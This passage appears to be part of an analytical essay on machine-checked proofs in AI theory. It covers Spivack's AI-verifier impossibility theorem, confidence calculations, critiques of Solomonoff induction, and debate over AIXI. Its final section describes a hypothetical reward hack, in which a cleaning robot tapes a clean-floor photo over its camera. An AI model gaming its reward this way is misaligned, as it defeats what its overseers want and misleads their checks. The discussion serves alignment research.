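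In the abstract of one of the programme's papers, Spivack states the verification result more narrowly, claiming that no institution can be a total, sound and complete verifier of AI "under diagonal constraints". A total verifier gives a verdict on every case, a sound one never certifies anything false, and a complete one certifies everything true. Proofs of this kind usually construct a system that looks up the verifier's verdict on itself and then does the opposite, so they apply only if such a system is among those the verifier must judge. Neither the essay nor the abstract defines "diagonal constraints" or "sufficiently expressive", so whether the theorem covers a particular verifier depends on how the Lean code defines them.

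Even on a generous reading, the essay goes too far in concluding that a safety design claims something formally impossible if it has AI systems of the same class audit each other. The theorem rules out only a verifier with all three properties. A verifier that may answer "don't know" is not total, so the theorem doesn't rule it out, and it can still be useful. For example, Con-leche is a checker for Lean proofs, written in Lean, with a soundness proof that Lean checked. It may decline a valid proof, as it did with the Riemann hypothesis, but its acceptances are still useful. The essay also recommends partial audits, a more reasonable conclusion to draw from the theorem.

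The argument about agency has a similar gap. According to the abstract, the programme defines genuine autonomous agency and proves that feedforward and stateless systems do not qualify. Lean can verify the proof that a stateless system fails the definition, but not whether the definition captures agency. Concluding that current AI architectures fail the definition also requires showing that they are stateless in the relevant sense. For example, a language model that writes notes and reads them later has a memory if the notes count as part of the system.

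Spivack does draw some of these distinctions. He calls the essay's central premise, that the system in question is perfectly self-contained, a strong one, and leaves open whether any current AI system is expressive enough for the verification theorem. He also warns in the abstract that the commentary on AI is not part of the theorems unless marked. Readers can apply that warning by replacing the suggestive names with neutral ones. "No V is total, sound and complete for class C" is a respectable theorem. If a conclusion about AI governance no longer seems to follow from it, the conclusion's apparent support came from the names rather than the theorem.

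### A calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that the proof of a theory's main theorem has a 0.97 chance of being correct. If it is correct, there is a 0.9 chance that the precise statement matches the informal one, and if the statements match, a 0.3 chance that the assumptions hold and the conclusion applies. The probability that the argument supports the claim is then 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 26.2 percent. A successful machine check might raise the first factor to 0.999, and the result to 27.0 percent.

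| Situation | Proof | Fidelity | Applicability | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful proof on paper | 0.97 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 26.2% |
| The same theorem after a check | 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 27.0% |
| The Lean statement is a doubtful match | 0.999 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 21.0% |
| The check exposes a restrictive assumption | 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.0% |
| The check shows an assumption is unnecessary | 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 36.0% |
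| Long proof that nobody has read | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 13.5% |

Even a perfect check could not raise confidence in the claim above 27 percent unless one of the other factors changed. But writing the formal statement often changes them. Yang restored a boundedness condition that narrows the actor-critic theorem, while Gupta's weaker measurability condition shows that formalization can also broaden a theorem. For a theorem that many people have already read, such discoveries may matter more than the kernel's result. If the figure falls after a successful check, the earlier confidence was too high.

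For a long proof that nobody has read, the check itself matters most, doubling the figure in the last row from 13.5 to 27.0 percent. A check would raise confidence in the Riemann hypothesis more, because the hypothesis is a claim about numbers and its estimate includes no factor for applicability.

The claim might be true even if this argument for it fails, so its total probability is higher than the product. If the claim would still have a 20 percent chance of being true in that case, the check raises the total from 41.0 to 41.6 percent, an even smaller gain than in the product.

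### Which universal machine?

Critics of universal intelligence mostly attack its applicability. One old objection is that the theory depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the example of predicting what follows ten zeros. In an ordinary programming language, "print 0 forever" is shorter than "print ten 0s, then 1s forever", so the predictor expects another 0. On a contrived machine the second program is shorter, and the predictor expects a 1. The theory provides no grounds for rejecting the contrived machine.

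Defenders reply that the choice of universal machine stops mattering as data accumulate. Any two Solomonoff priors dominate each other up to a constant factor, and Neth uses Blackwell and Dubins's theorem to conclude that their predictions about the whole future converge with probability one. Sterkenburg points out that if one fixes two machines and then collects more and more data, the difference in complexity per bit vanishes, but once the data are fixed, one can find two machines whose probabilities for those data differ by any ratio. Scientists always have a finite amount of data, so the reply is weakest in the case they need it for. It is weaker still for AIXI, because a dogmatic prior can keep the agent from ever collecting the data that would correct that prior.

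A proof assistant could settle the convergence claim, but not the question of which machine is natural. Formalizing the claim would require some care, because Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is about probability measures and a Solomonoff prior is only a semimeasure. If the missing probability goes to sequences that end, Neth's argument works, because each prior is a mixture that contains all the others. If one instead rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, each prior grows by a factor that can keep increasing along a sequence, so the constant ratio between two priors is no longer guaranteed. Two rescaled priors still converge on data from any computable source, which is all that most defenders need.

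### Neth's dilemma

Another common objection is that nobody can use an uncomputable predictor. The usual reply is that computers can approximate it. Neth argues that this reply undermines the reply about convergence, because computable approximations need not converge to each other.

The reason is an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Laplace's rule, a simple predictor, shows how it works. The rule estimates the chance that the next bit is 1 as (number of 1s so far + 1)/(number of bits so far + 2). We can build a sequence that starts with 0 and always continues with the bit that has the lower probability under the rule, or with 0 in a tie. After 0, the chance of a 1 is 1/3, so the next bit is 1. After 01 it is 1/2, so the next bit is 0. After 010 it is 2/5, so the next bit is 1. The result is 010101…, which a very short program can generate. Laplace's rule never gives the bit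 that actually comes next a probability above ½, so it gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero.

Another computable predictor gives half its weight to Laplace's rule and half to "the bits alternate, starting with 0". After ten alternating bits, this mixture gives the correct next bit a probability of 0.9998, while Laplace's rule gives it ½. As the alternating bits continue, the mixture's probability that the sequence will alternate forever approaches 1, while under Laplace's rule it stays at 0. But the mixture is computable too, so it fails in the same way on some other computable sequence.

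All computable approximations to Solomonoff's predictor have such blind spots, and different approximations can have different ones. Admitting only approximations that rule out the same sequences would exclude some computable patterns in advance, which the theory was supposed to avoid. Giving the approximation more computing time as data arrive does not remove the blind spots either because, as Sterkenburg notes, if a program determines when to stop calculating, the whole arrangement is again a computable predictor.

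Neth considers the reply that an agent's real probabilities are Solomonoff's, and the approximations are only tools for reporting them. Neth grants that this would escape the dilemma, but doubts that a physical agent can have uncomputable probabilities. The real disagreement is about what it means for an agent to hold a belief. The mathematics on both sides is easy enough to machine-check, but a check would not change anybody's position.

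### Conflicting demands of computability

Sterkenburg's broader criticism is that a universal prediction method should be computable and should learn every pattern that a computable method could learn, but Putnam's argument shows that no method does both. Solomonoff and Levin's theory can be seen as an attempt to get as close as possible by using a weaker sense of "computable".

The attempt partly succeeds. No computable measure dominates all computable measures, but some lower semicomputable semimeasures dominate all lower semicomputable semimeasures. These semimeasures give the probabilities of whole strings, so predicting that the next bit after x is 1 requires dividing the probability of x1 by the probability of x. If the estimate for x1 rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while the estimate for x rises from 0.4 to 0.9, their ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.33. Approximating both probabilities from below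 therefore does not guarantee an approximation of the prediction from below.

Sterkenburg proves that no program can approximate the predictor's probabilities from below. If one could, we could feed the predictor 1s until the estimated probability of another 1 rose above ½, then add a 0, and repeat. Each run of 1s would end, because the predictor would eventually learn to expect 1s if the run continued. The estimates never exceed the true probabilities, so the true probability of a 1 would also be above ½ just before each 0. The sequence would be computable, but the predictor would fail to converge on it, which contradicts Solomonoff's theorem. The predictions are therefore only limit computable. If we admit all limit-computable methods as competitors, Putnam's argument applies again, this time to programs that can consult a halting oracle.

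Defenders call Solomonoff's predictor a "gold standard", an ideal that can be approached but not reached. Sterkenburg answers that any computable method counts as an approximation for some choice of machine and time limit. One reply to the AIXI Labs announcement describes large language models as the best known approximation to AIXI. By Sterkenburg's argument, this description means little until someone specifies the machine and the limits, and shows empirically that the models get closer to that ideal as they improve.

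Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory justifies Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. The predictor converges because it dominates every computable source, and it would also converge with many other sets of positive weights. A Lean proof could settle this part of the dispute, since it makes explicit exactly which hypotheses a theorem uses, and Milovanov's version already holds for any universal semimeasure. Defenders can still point out that the error bound is smaller for sources with more weight, so simplicity weights make the predictor learn simple sources faster. This is an advantage only if the world's patterns are simple in the chosen language, so the argument again depends on the choice of machine.

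### Reward as a signal

A commenter on the same announcement argues that AIXI solves the wrong problem. AIXI maximises reward, but people who train AI systems use reward to signal what behaviour they want. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward whenever a camera shows a clean floor. Taping a photograph of a clean floor over the lens would earn the reward every time, and AIXI would do this if it expected more reward from it than from cleaning. The commenter would rather study assistance games, in which an agent tries to help a person whose goals it has to infer. Such an agent could recognise that a reward earned with the photograph is no evidence of what the person wants.

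Earlier work concluded that no choice of rewards reliably signals the intended behavior to advanced agents like AIXI. The commenter finds this unsurprising because the formal problem never required reward to work as a signal. The commenter thinks that current practice combines pretraining with short episodes in which people can judge the reward fairly easily, and that companies would abandon this combination only for something that also conveyed what they want.

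AIXI Labs answers part of the objection in its announcement. It says the central problem is how to teach an agent to act on people's behalf without the agent corrupting the teaching. One founder provisionally takes the "modest stance" that AIXI is the minimal model rich enough to capture the difficulties of aligning superintelligence. On this view, the robot with the photograph is a reason to study AIXI, because the failure is easy to see in the model. The company also says that textbook reinforcement learning misses the problem because it assumes there are no traps from which an agent cannot recover. In the discussion, a defender adds that the group will not advocate training language models to be more like AIXI, and if anything will advocate against it.

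These replies justify using AIXI to study a failure, which is easier than showing that real systems will behave like AIXI. The commenter accepts that a sequence of agents could be defined to converge to something like AIXI, but sees little reason to think that popular training methods produce such a sequence. AIXI Labs believes that increasingly powerful agents with long horizons do converge towards some version of AIXI, but acknowledges that this claim needs more rigor. A proof assistant could check a proof that a precisely defined sequence of agents converges, or that AIXI tapes over the lens in a precisely defined room. Researchers would have to test trained systems to find out whether they are becoming more like AIXI.
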